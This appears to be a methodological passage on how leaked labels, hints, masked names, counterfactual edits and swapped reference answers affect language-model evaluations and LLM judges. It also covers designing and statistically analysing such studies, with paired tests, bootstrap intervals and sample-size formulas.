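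A fact-checker's choice of sources may be a strong clue to the verdict. In *RW-Post*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini on social media posts that the website Snopes had checked. The model was right 30.6% of the time when given only the text of the post, and 84.5% when it also received the evidence Snopes had cited. A system built on the same model that had to find its own evidence on the web scored 57.8%. The cited sources were legitimate, but someone who already knew the verdict had picked them to support it. Some of the 27-point difference between the last two scores must also come from searches that failed to find good evidence, and the test cannot separate the two causes.

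Xu and colleagues blocked major fact-checking sites from the web searches, along with any page dated on or after the day of the fact-check. They also removed images with watermarks such as "fake". But a fact-check can appear well after the claim, so the searches could still return pages published in between, including other people's attempts to debunk the claim.

Another remedy keeps the fact-checker's article but deletes the verdict. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, had GPT-4o-mini delete every sentence that stated or strongly implied whether the claim was true, and used the rest as evidence. This stops a model from reading the answer directly, but the remaining text still contains most of an argument for one side.

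In the medical audit, this kind of deletion did not make the diagnosis harder to predict. The benchmark's check rejected 34.6% of the summaries for stating the diagnosis, yet 46.9% of those that passed still contained a diagnosis word. Zhu, Li and Mao trained a simple classifier, which only weighs the words in a text, to predict the diagnosis from the summaries that passed. It was right 49.1% of the time, and 49.5% after they deleted the diagnosis words. When they also deleted words about tests, treatment, the hospital stay and the patient's history, it scored 49.9%, compared with about 36% from the main complaint alone. Many of the most useful words described symptoms, such as "melena" (black stools).

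In *RAEGNet*, Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) filtered the evidence given to a fake-news detection system in two steps. They automatically removed pages with explicit verdicts, then had a language model screen the rest for implicit ones. After this filtering, adding evidence from after the news item raised accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.8 points on three datasets. This small gain does not establish that the filters worked, because the system relied mainly on the news item itself. Removing all the evidence lowered accuracy by only 2.4 to 3.3 points, so the gain would have been small even if the filters had missed many leaks.

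### Restricting evidence by date

Search engines let users exclude pages published after a certain date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested these filters with 393 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose answers were already known. They set Google's filter to the day each question opened and retrieved about 100 pages per question. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that day, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer directly. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. A system that reads only the first few results would encounter fewer leaks.

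The later information got past the filter in several ways. A database of missile tests was first published in 2017 but was updated with new launches until 2023. An article from 2016 had a box of related stories, including one about a launch in December 2023. A page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. The hardest leak to filter was a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 and listed no war. A reader could infer from it that there had been no war by 2024, although no sentence said so.

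El Lahib and colleagues then had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, make forecasts for 93 of the questions. They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 0 for perfect forecasts and 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The model scored 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with pages free of later information, and 0.108 with pages that contained major leaks, so nearly all the apparent benefit of searching came from leakage. This test is close to a worst case, because every question had at least one page that revealed the answer, and the model read the leaking pages without the clean ones that would normally appear alongside them.

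A date limit can fail even if every page is as old as it appears. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "October 7" limited to pages from before 2022. The results prominently feature articles about conflict in the Middle East, although the date became associated with the Israel-Hamas conflict only in 2023. A similar search for "June 18" does not favor such articles. Today's search engine ranks old pages partly by what has happened since. Archived copies would exclude changes made to pages after the cut-off date, but the ranking problem would remain if a current search engine still selected which copies the model reads.

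### Masking names

Researchers also mask names, either to hide the answer in a text or to stop a model from recognising a case from its training data. But the mask can itself be a clue. When Zhu, Li and Mao replaced diagnosis words in the summaries with a placeholder, their classifier's accuracy rose from 49.1% to 52.5%. The number and position of the placeholders probably revealed how often and where the summary had named the diagnosis, which differs between diseases. Deleting the words avoided the problem.

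Placeholders made hardly any difference to the language models. This makes sense because the classifier had trained on masked summaries and could learn which placeholder patterns went with which disease, while the language models had no such training. A language model might be able to learn these patterns if its prompt included masked examples with their answers.

Masking can also remove information that the model should have. About a third of the presentation-time records named a diagnosis, often a long-standing condition that the emergency doctor would have known about. This may be why deleting diagnosis names lowered accuracy on these records too, from 25.4% to 21.4%.

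Lu and Setiawan used masking to test for memorised answers. They replaced the names of people, places and other entities in 2,554 AVeriTeC claims and asked Qwen3-14B to judge the claims without any evidence. The last column shows the scores of a rule that labels every claim "refuted".

| Measure | Original claims | Masked claims | Always "refuted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.0% | 67.8% | 67.9% |
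| Supported claims judged correctly (of 819) | 42.1% | 13.1% | 0% |
| Refuted claims judged correctly (of 1,735) | 84.6% | 93.7% | 100% |
| *J* | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0 |

The 3-point drop in accuracy understates how much the model needed the names. With the names masked, it answered "refuted" more often, so it got about 238 fewer supported claims right and about 158 more refuted ones, changes that nearly cancel in the total. *J* fell by three-quarters, and the model's accuracy on masked claims was no better than that of the rule that never reads them.

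Lu and Setiawan attribute most of the collapse to the model no longer being able to use the names to recall how each story ended. Their control was the same test on GPT-2-XL, whose training data end in 2017, before nearly all of the claims. GPT-2-XL accepted more of the supported claims when the names were masked. But it was right on only 60.6% of the original claims, worse than always answering "refuted", so it had little knowledge of any kind that masking could remove.

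They also compared true and false claims. Masking lowered the probability that Qwen3-14B gave to "true" by 28 points for true claims and 9 points for false ones. For GPT-2-XL, the two changes were almost equal. This is better evidence, but Qwen3-14B already rejected most of the false claims, so the probability it gave to "true" had less room to fall for them.

Masking also made some claims impossible to judge. The software mistook COVID-19 for a person, so "Russia has developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19" became a claim that some country had developed a vaccine to fight some person. The model's probability for "true" fell from 1.00 to 0.00. The experiment clearly shows that the model depended on names, but less clearly that it used them to recall outcomes rather than to draw on ordinary background knowledge.

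### Editing the evidence so that the right answer flips

Masking removes information, and a model that then gives a default answer can still score well. *Counterfactual evidence* avoids this by changing the text so that a different answer becomes correct. A model that ignores the text will keep its old answer, which is now wrong. If the edits change some correct answers from yes to no and others from no to yes, a model that always gives the same answer will fail too.

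*Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (Windisch, Koechli and colleagues, 2026) applied this to 250 published cancer trials. Models had to decide whether each trial had met its main goal, and 58.4% of the trials had. The researchers reversed the reported result in each abstract and changed as little else as possible. They also tested the models with only the title or only the DOI, the code that identifies a paper online.

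| What the model received | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Title only | 82% | 88% | 79% |
| DOI only | 67% | 63% | 63% |
| Edited title and abstract | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| Edited title and abstract, with the original DOI | 99% | 97% | 95% |

In the last two rows, the correct answer is the reversed one. A model that answered from memory would have scored close to zero there, so the models clearly followed the text they were given. Adding the original DOI, which might have helped them recall the real result, lowered accuracy by at most one point.

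The models could nevertheless guess many results without the abstract. Only 13 of the 250 titles needed editing, so titles that openly reported the result cannot explain accuracies of 79% to 88%. The models must have used subtler hints in the titles or remembered some of the trials. Accuracy with the DOI alone was only slightly above the 58.4% for always answering "positive", but *J* was between 0.26 and 0.31, so the DOI helped separate positive trials from negative ones. It may have helped even if the models didn't remember the trial, since a DOI can indicate the journal and year, and some journals may publish more positive trials than others.

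The test is less informative about reasoning. Abstracts usually state the trial's result outright, and Windisch and colleagues edited the conclusions of all 250, so a model could score 99% by finding the stated result without interpreting any figures. Similarly, if a fact-checker's verdict has leaked into the evidence and a researcher reverses both the facts and the verdict, a model that copies the verdict will pass. Changing the facts but not the verdict would be more revealing. In the vitamin C study, for example, a researcher could restore the abstract's conclusion and make the two rates of the pain syndrome equal. A model that still answered "yes" would be following the conclusion over the figures.

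Editing an abstract can also make it easier to classify. GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher on the edited abstracts than on the originals, perhaps because the new sentences stated the result more plainly. Windisch and colleagues acknowledge that unnatural wording might have given the models a clue. Rewriting the same sentences without changing the result would show how much rewording alone affects the scores.

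Shah's study made similar edits but scored the answers differently. Shah altered key details in the sentences most relevant to each claim and still counted the original verdict as correct. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on English claims fell from 80.00% to 16.84%. Since 181 of the 190 claims were false, this mostly means that the model stopped answering "refuted". That is a serious weakness in a tool that may encounter doctored evidence. But the prompt told the model to base its verdict on the documents provided, so it should change its answer when they no longer contradict the claim. Windisch and colleagues would have counted the same behaviour as a success. To interpret such a fall, a researcher needs to establish which verdict the edited evidence supports and count how often the model gives it.

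## What changes when the model is supposed to follow the reference answer?

In *reference-based grading*, a language model, usually called a *judge*, receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and determines whether the candidate matches the reference. The judge is supposed to follow the reference, so ignoring it is an error even if the judge's own knowledge is correct.

The reference answer makes grading much easier. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, had models grade answers to competition mathematics problems and compared the grades with those of a reliable rule-based checker. They measured agreement using Scott's π, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. DeepSeek V3 scored 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it. A Qwen3 model about 400 times smaller scored 0.97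 with the reference. Judges in *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) could even grade answers to questions they had answered wrongly themselves.

The quality of the reference can matter more than the quality of the judge. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found that the small model Qwen 2.5 7B, given better references, agreed with human graders more than GPT-4o did with references written by a model.

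### Four judges that look the same

One question is who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup, and the reference answer is Gianluigi Buffon. A judge model that can produce this answer itself can grade perfectly without using the reference. A researcher can test whether the judge uses the reference by replacing it with a wrong answer, such as Jens Lehmann. The judge should then accept "Lehmann" and reject "Buffon".

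A swapped reference is a wrong label, but a good judge follows it, whereas a good model resisted Sayin and colleagues' physician when the physician was always wrong. The table shows what four kinds of judge would do, assuming each knows the true answer.

| The judge accepts a candidate if | "Lehmann" | "Buffon" | Accuracy with swapped references |
|---|---|---|---|
| It matches the reference | Accepts | Rejects | 100% |
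| It matches the judge's own knowledge | Rejects | Accepts | 0% |
| It matches both | Rejects | Rejects | 50% |
| It matches either | Accepts | Accepts | 50% |

With the original reference, all four would accept "Buffon", reject "Lehmann" and score 100%. An ordinary test of a judge therefore can't distinguish them, just as a test with correct labels can't distinguish a model that reads the text well from one that copies the label.

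In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 13 judges from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. They used 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (general knowledge), SciQ (science) and PopQA (mostly "who" questions), and 452 from FreshQA, where some of the facts change over time. A *random swap* replaced the reference with another answer of the same type from the same dataset, such as a different person's name. A *plausible swap* replaced it with a mistake that someone might make, written by GPT-5. Each judge graded two candidate answers against each reference, one that matched it and one that did not.

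The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy seven of the judges lost when the reference was swapped. In the random-swap test, all seven had scored above 92% with the original references.

| Judge | NQ-Open, random | PopQA, random | FreshQA, random | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 27.1 | 32.8 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 13.0 | 24.8 | 41.1 | 16.4 |
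| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33.4 | 13.5 | 26.2 | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 24.2 | 7.3 | 16.2 | 57.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 28.9 | 13.0 | 28.4 | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking version | 7.2 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 13.8 | 3.5 |

Lee and colleagues write that all the judges lost substantial accuracy, but GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points. The version of Qwen-3-30B that reasons before answering lost far less than the version that does not. The reasoning version of the smaller Qwen-3-4B, however, still lost 40 points on SciQ with random swaps.

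The judges also failed in different ways. These are the acceptance rates on SciQ with random swaps:

| Judge | Accepted candidates that matched the reference | Accepted candidates that did not | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% | 0.00 |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking version | 92.7% | 76.0% | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47.1% | 76.9% | −0.30 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% | 0.91 |

GPT-4o behaved as if a candidate had to be both true and a match for the reference answer, so it rejected nearly everything. Qwen-3-4B mostly accepted candidates that met either condition. Qwen-2.5-72B came closest to grading from its own knowledge, and accepted the true answer more often than the one that matched the reference. Lee and colleagues emphasise the rejection of matching answers, which describes GPT-4o well but leaves out most of the two Qwen models' errors.

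Some of these references were absurd, such as a random swap that made the actor Bing Russell Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. A person who saw that in an answer key would report a mistake, but the judges could only answer "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". The plausible swaps are a better guide to how judges handle outdated or mistaken keys, and they caused much smaller losses. Outside SciQ, GPT-4o lost 8 to 13 points and most other judges lost less than 6.

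### Does the judge's own knowledge cause the errors?

Lee and colleagues conclude that judges rely on their own knowledge more than on the reference. Their results support this, since judges lost less accuracy on questions whose answers change quickly, where that knowledge was presumably weaker.

Another of their tests is harder to interpret. They took questions on which the judge's answer differed from the original reference and made the judge's answer the new reference. Accuracy was almost the same with either reference. This fits the idea that judges grade well when the reference agrees with them. But the original reference contradicted the judge on these questions, so a judge that always preferred its own answer should have been less accurate with the original reference. Perhaps judges override a reference only when they are confident, and they were unsure of these answers, most of which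 were wrong.

Lee and colleagues tried four remedies, all on GPT-4o. The table gives the average accuracy lost over the four datasets.

| Prompt | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.5 | 13.6 |
| Told to use only the reference and ignore outside knowledge | 24.2 | 12.3 |
| Given worked examples with swapped references | 34.2 | 16.0 |
| Asked to reason first | 39.3 | 7.6 |
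| Asked to reason several times, with a majority vote | 41.1 | 5.7 |

The explicit instruction helped most with random swaps, but two-thirds of the loss remained. Reasoning before grading roughly halved the loss with plausible swaps and slightly increased it with random ones. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct grade into a wrong one after a random swap. In all 50, GPT-4o had used its own knowledge to overrule the reference. These results may not apply to models trained to reason, which had much less need of a remedy.

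### When the key is wrong or incomplete

A judge that follows the reference perfectly will reproduce the reference's mistakes. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), grading by reference wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. A match with the reference was therefore good evidence that an answer was right, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence that it was wrong.

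Overruling the reference answer can even be reasonable. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports a manual check of 30 grades by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", but the reference answered a narrower question about who played the girl in the 2003 film. The candidate answer explained that the two children have no names in the story. Gemini accepted it, which was an error because it didn't match the reference, though accepting it was arguably right for the reader.

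References also come from different sources. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a benchmark in which people labelled 15 of 54 directories and a model tuned to agree with them labelled the other 39. The benchmark's scores mostly measure agreement with that model. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had each judge answer the question itself, then use its own answer as the reference. On one set of exam questions, this improved grading only for judges that could answer more than half of the questions correctly. A judge whose own answer is wrong may reject a correct candidate answer because the two don't match.

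Newer judges seem to grade very accurately when the reference is sound. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten reasoning models 600 very hard questions with candidate answers and verified reference answers. Across 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort, average accuracy was 96.5%. However, when at least 90% of the combinations agreed on a grade, the study treated that grade as correct. All 60 agreed on 429 questions, so every judge was right on those by definition. If the judges had all overruled the same reference answer, the study would have counted their grades as correct.

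### Labelled examples can make a judge lenient

Even when the reference is right, other labels in the prompt can influence the grade. Researchers often show a judge a few graded examples, each marked "yes" (accept) or "no" (reject). Those verdicts are about other questions so, like a constant hint, they contain no information about the new answer.

In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had a judge, Llama-3.1-8B, compare a video model's answers with reference answers. They varied how many of the four examples in the judge's prompt had a "yes" verdict. The main test used the same 200 video-model answers throughout, so only the judge's examples could change the grades. Two people also graded these answers, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements. Under this human-led consensus, 56.5% of the answers on NExT-QA, a set of questions about videos, were accepted.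 The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

| "Yes" among the four examples | Judge accepted | False accepts | False rejects | *J* | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| 2 (first set) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| 2 (second set) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 0.18 | 0.84 |

With three "yes" examples, the judge's acceptance rate was 30 points higher than the human consensus, while a matching skew towards "no" had almost no effect. On a second dataset, MSVD-QA, the same "yes"-skewed examples raised the judge's acceptance rate to 83.0%, compared with 63.5% for the human consensus.

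The examples changed the judge's threshold (the criterion) far more than its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (*d′*). With three "yes" examples, *d′* was within the range of the other sets, but the criterion fell to −1.12, against −0.08 to −0.16 for the others. The judge agreed with the consensus 63.5% of the time, also within the range of the other sets (59% to 68.5%), so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the shift.

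A benchmark usually reports the judge's acceptance rate as the accuracy of the system being tested. If that system's true accuracy is *t*, its reported score is

false positive rate + *J* × *t*.

With three "yes" examples, the judge accepted 76% of the wrong answers. If its error rates stayed the same for other systems, a system that was right 30% of the time would score 81% and one that was right 80% of the time would score 90%, shrinking a 50-point difference to 9 points. A team that graded a new method with these examples and an old one with balanced examples could report a large gain even if the answers had not improved.

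Some grading procedures let a judge's mistakes raise the score but never lower it. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), software first accepts every answer to a search question that exactly matches the reference, and the judge grades only the rest. The judge can accept a correct answer that is worded differently, or wrongly accept a bad one, but it can't reject an exact match.

The evidence for the one-sided effect of examples is limited. Only one set of examples was skewed towards "yes", and it was used for both datasets. It also contained a different mix of question types. Ahmad and colleagues found higher scores with a single "yes" example than with a single "no" example, by 5 points on NExT-QA and 7 on MSVD-QA, but scores on NExT-QA varied by 18 points depending on which single example they used. They tested one small judge from 2024 and did not try a stronger skew towards "no".

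They suggest that the judge already leaned towards "yes", so "no" examples first had to overcome this lean. The judge's acceptance rates on NExT-QA don't show this, because with balanced examples it accepted slightly fewer answers than the consensus did. Other judges do err towards acceptance. Among the three best small judges in *SLMJury* (2026), 60% to 65% of errors were wrong acceptances. But Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that this varies greatly between models. On questions where the judges nearly all agreed, every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a wrong acceptance and every error by GPT-5.5 was a wrong rejection. More detailed prompts with graded examples also reduced wrong acceptances from 81.3% to 52.4% of errors.

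### Is an expert's answer context or leakage?

In Chandak and colleagues' method, one model answers a question without seeing the reference, and another uses the reference to grade the answer. Showing the reference to the first model would be leakage, but the second can legitimately see it because anyone who grades this way will have an answer key. If someone cited DeepSeek V3's 0.98 to show that it can check answers to new questions, for which no key exists, the reference would be leakage there too, and the relevant figure would be the 0.72.

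Multiple-choice options raise the same question. They always include the correct answer, and their wording can give it away. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to choose among the options without seeing the question, and it scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would give about 10%. Showing the options is legitimate if the claim is that a model can pass multiple-choice exams, but not if the claim is that it can answer people's questions, since people rarely supply a list of possible answers.

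Decision support is more contentious. The argument for including the physician's opinion is that the tool will have that opinion available in practice, as in the consultations Lopez and colleagues simulated, and that a model should get credit for using it well.

Including a physician's opinion in the prompt can be considered leakage because the model may get credit for the physician's work. This is especially likely when researchers take the opinion from a finished medical record, which contains the final diagnosis after testing rather than the provisional one a physician would have when asking for help.

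The objection is even stronger when the same physician supplies both the hint and the reference label. Suppose a physician is right about 85 of 100 patients, and later biopsies show which ones. One model copies every diagnosis, while another corrects 10 of the 15 mistakes and changes nothing else.

| Source of the reference label | Model that copies | Model that corrects 10 mistakes |
|---|---|---|
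| The same physician | 100% | 90% |
| Biopsy | 85% | 95% |

When a decision-support model is scored against the physician's opinion, a model that corrects the physician's mistakes is more useful but scores worse, because each correction counts as an error. Decision support therefore needs a reference label that does not depend on the opinion in the prompt. In grading, the answer key can be both the input and the standard, because the task is defined as agreement with the key.

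Much of the dispute arises because people have different uses in mind. A tool that turns a physician's written diagnosis into a billing code is supposed to follow that diagnosis, much as a model grading answers is supposed to follow its answer key. But a tool that gives second opinions is supposed to reject the physician's diagnosis when it is wrong, so a fair test needs diagnoses that are wrong about as often as they are in practice.

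Whether expert labels in the prompt are a problem depends on what the score is used to claim, as well as on how the model will be used. If a second-opinion tool scores 95% with physicians' provisional diagnoses in its prompt, the score is evidence that the combination of physician and model works, but not that the model alone could correctly diagnose 95% of patients.

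## How should such a study be designed and reported?

The right design depends on what the researcher wants to claim. This table gives the smallest set of conditions that can support each claim.

| Claim | Smallest set of conditions |
|---|---|
| The model judges cases well on its own | No-hint baseline, compared with the base rate |
| The stated answer changes the model's answers | Always-yes and always-no |
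| The model still uses the case when it has a hint | Always-yes and always-no |
| A hint makes the model use the case better | Always-yes, always-no, no-hint baseline and placebo prompt |
| The model accepts right advice and resists wrong advice | No-hint baseline (run twice), correct labels and wrong labels |
| An expert's authority adds to the effect of the answer | The same right and wrong hints, from the expert and with no source |
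| Model and expert together beat either alone | No-hint baseline, the expert alone, and the model with the expert's real answers, all scored against an independent reference label |
| The model follows a supplied reference | Correct references and swapped references |

Testing only correct labels is never enough. In *Check My Work?*, correct suggestions raised GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy by up to 14.7 percentage points, and incorrect ones lowered it by up to 15. Someone who tested only correct suggestions would conclude that suggestions help.

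In a yes/no task, the always-yes and always-no runs also supply the correct-label and wrong-label results. Five prompts per case therefore cover the first five rows: two identical prompts without a hint, one placebo, and one with each hint. These prompts will not reveal whether a label is hidden in the case text. Testing for that requires edited or masked versions of the text.

### Assigning hints by coin toss

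A researcher who can't run every case with both hints can toss a coin for each case to decide whether the hint in its prompt is "yes" or "no". The hint then carries no information about the reference label, apart from chance imbalances. Assigning equal numbers of "yes" and "no" hints among the yes-cases, and likewise among the no-cases, removes those imbalances.

Coin tosses also make it easy to vary several things at once. A second toss can decide whether the hint is attributed to a physician or given without a source, and a third can decide where it appears in the prompt. One run then gives estimates of all three effects.

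A regression can separate the effect of the case from the effect of the hint. Let *truth* be +½ for a yes-case and −½ for a no-case, and let *hint* be +½ for "yes" and −½ for "no". With *z* as in the formula for *d′*, the equation is

*z*(probability of answering "yes") = β₀ + β₁ × truth + β₂ × hint + β₃ × truth × hint.

Statisticians call this a probit regression. *Distinct alpha networks modulate different aspects of perceptual decision-making* uses a similar equation to model people's reports of whether they saw a pattern, with measures of brain activity in place of the hint. The last column below shows the results of applying the regression to the earlier invented example. In that example, when the hint was "yes", the model answered "yes" to 95% of yes-cases and 70% of no-cases, and when the hint was "no", it answered "yes" to 25% and 5%.

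| Coefficient | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Average lean towards "yes" (minus the average criterion) | −0.04 |
| β₁ (truth) | *d′*, averaged over the two hints | 1.05 |
| β₂ (hint) | How far the hint moves the criterion | 2.24 |
| β₃ (truth × hint) | *d′* with a "yes" hint minus *d′* with a "no" hint | 0.15 |

The hint had about twice as much influence on this model as the case did. Selective reliance appears mainly in β₁, which is positive here, so the model agreed with more of the right hints (95%) than the wrong ones (73%). The interaction, β₃, shows only whether the model separates the cases better under one hint than under the other, though it is easily mistaken for a measure of selective reliance.

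In the correct-label condition, hint and truth are the same number for every case, and their product is always ¼. The equation shrinks to

*z*(probability of answering "yes") = (β₀ + ¼β₃) + (β₁ + β₂) × truth.

The data now determine only the sum β₁ + β₂, which is 3.29 in the example. A model that read the cases well and ignored the hint (β₁ = 3.29, β₂ = 0) would give the same answers as one that followed the hint and ignored the cases (β₁ = 0, β₂ = 3.29). Adding cases would not help, because the hint would match the correct label in those too. The wrong-label condition provides a second equation, β₁ − β₂ = −1.20. Solving the two equations gives β₁ = 1.05 (half the sum of the slopes) and β₂ = 2.24 (half their difference).

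The variance inflation factor is a standard check for predictors that overlap too much. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* reports low values, below 3, for its regressions. If a study used only correct labels, the factor would be infinite because the label and the correct answer would always match.

These coefficients compare one hint with the other. Testing whether hints in general lower *d′* requires some cases with no hint, so a random draw among three options replaces the coin toss. If the same case appears more than once, the regression also needs a term for each case's difficulty, because two answers to one case are not independent. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, recommends these models, called generalised linear mixed models, for analysing AI tests.

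### Is the difference larger than chance?

Only 16% of more than 400 papers that introduced benchmarks reported any statistics, according to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026).

In the invented example, accuracy was 75% without a hint and 69% in the always-yes run. Both runs used the same 200 cases, so the researcher can compare them case by case. Suppose the answers break down like this:

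| | Right in both runs | Right only without the hint | Right only with the hint | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-cases (120) | 89 | 1 | 25 | 5 |
| No-cases (80) | 23 | 37 | 1 | 19 |
| All (200) | 112 | 38 | 26 | 24 |

*McNemar's test* uses only the 64 cases that were right in one run and wrong in the other. It checks whether they split more unevenly than 64 coin tosses would. A split of 38 to 26 is not unusual. The ordinary version of the test gives a *p*-value of 0.13, meaning that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven 13% of the time. The exact version gives 0.17, and a compromise called mid-*p* gives 0.14. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* recommends the ordinary or mid-*p* version, because the exact one needs more cases to detect the same difference.

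The hint changed many answers, although the 95% interval for the change in accuracy, from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 2, includes zero. It made 37 of the 60 right answers on no-cases wrong and corrected 25 of the 30 wrong answers on yes-cases, and these changes largely cancelled out in overall accuracy. The change in *J* is the sum of the changes in the two accuracy rates, +0.20 for yes-cases and −0.45 for no-cases, so *J* fell by 0.25. The 95% interval for that fall is about 0.11 to 0.39, which excludes zero.

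A *paired bootstrap* gives a similar interval without a formula. The researcher draws 120 yes-cases and 80 no-cases at random, allowing repeats and keeping each case's two answers together, then recalculates the change in *J*. The researcher repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) uses a paired bootstrap with 10,000 rounds to compare methods of answering multiple-choice questions, and reports how many wrong answers each method corrected and how many right answers it made wrong.

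Based on simulations, Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 cases, and there are only 80 no-cases here for estimating *J*. The formula used for the interval above is also only approximate at that size. Arawjo's free software, *evalstats*, selects a method based on the number of cases and the type of data.

### Repeated runs

Some of the 64 changes might have happened without any hint. If a second no-hint run changes 20 of the 200 answers, random variation clearly accounts for some of the 64 changes, but it can't account for all of them. Subtracting 20 from 64 would give only a rough estimate of the hint's effect, because the hint may also stop some answers from varying.

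Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this *prediction noise* from *data noise*, which comes from using one set of questions rather than another equally suitable one. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, prediction noise was typically larger than data noise when both models answered the same questions. Averaging several answers to each question can therefore reduce the total noise considerably. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if the analysis ignores that they answered the same questions. Pairing their answers lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

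Repeated runs can't replace new cases. NIST distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Running a model on 200 patients' records a hundred times would measure its accuracy on those records almost perfectly, but leave a lot of uncertainty about how it would do with other patients.

### How many cases does a five-point difference need?

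For two runs on the same cases, let *D* be the share of cases that are right in one run and wrong in the other, and let *d* be the difference in accuracy to detect. The required number of cases is about

7.85 × (*D* − *d*²) / *d*².

The 7.85 comes from two conventions, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For *d* = 0.05, the formula gives:

| Share of cases that change (*D*) | Cases needed |
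|---|---|
| 10% | about 310 |
| 20% | about 620 |
| 32% (as in the example) | about 1,000 |
| 47% | about 1,470 |

The last row shows what to expect if runs with accuracies of 65% and 60% made unrelated mistakes. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* points out that *D* can't be smaller than the difference in accuracy. The possible range is therefore wide, so a small pilot is worth running first.

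Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, uses the same two accuracies with a correlation of 0.30 between the runs and calculates that 1,028 cases are needed. By that standard, the 445 questions that Sayin and colleagues used could reliably detect a difference of about 7.6 points. Their largest effects were many times bigger than that, but 445 questions were too few to establish whether the small ones were real.

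Kotawala also describes an easy mistake in calculating the sample size. Three common calculators give 736 for this comparison, and a user might multiply that by 0.70 to allow for the correlation. The result, 515, is half the correct number, and a study of that size would miss a real five-point difference about half the time. One of the three calculators, G\*Power, has a separate option for McNemar's test, which *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains. With this option, the user enters the share of cases that change.

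The opposite mistake is to ignore the pairing. Kotawala took the formula for separate samples in Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) and applied it to 40 comparisons between models that had answered the same questions. At the median, it required 2.15 times as many questions as the paired formula.

Differences in *J* are harder to detect than differences in accuracy, because each of the two rates in *J* is estimated from only some of the cases. Even with equal numbers of yes- and no-cases, detecting a change of 0.05 in *J* takes about four times as many cases as detecting a five-point change in accuracy, or roughly 4,000 in the example. Cases that share a source, such as several questions about one patient, provide less information than the same number of unrelated cases, so the bootstrap should resample whole patients rather than individual questions.

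A study that is too small can leave even a large difference unresolved. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models located the files that needed fixing in well-known benchmark tasks and in similar tasks from outside the benchmark. With 100 pairs of tasks, GPT-4.1 was right 71% of the time on the benchmark tasks and 61% on the others, but the interval for the gap ran from −3 to +23 points, and the paper called the result inconclusive.

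### Controls with a known answer

A *negative control* is a run with no effect to find, and a *positive control* is a run in which the researcher has planted one. If the method finds an effect in the first or misses the planted one in the second, its other results are suspect.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, show what a positive control can reveal. They check for contamination by comparing a model's accuracy on published questions and on reworded versions, because a model that had memorised the published wording should do better on the originals. To test the method on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, they trained a small model on 100 of the questions with their answers and held back another 100 for comparison.

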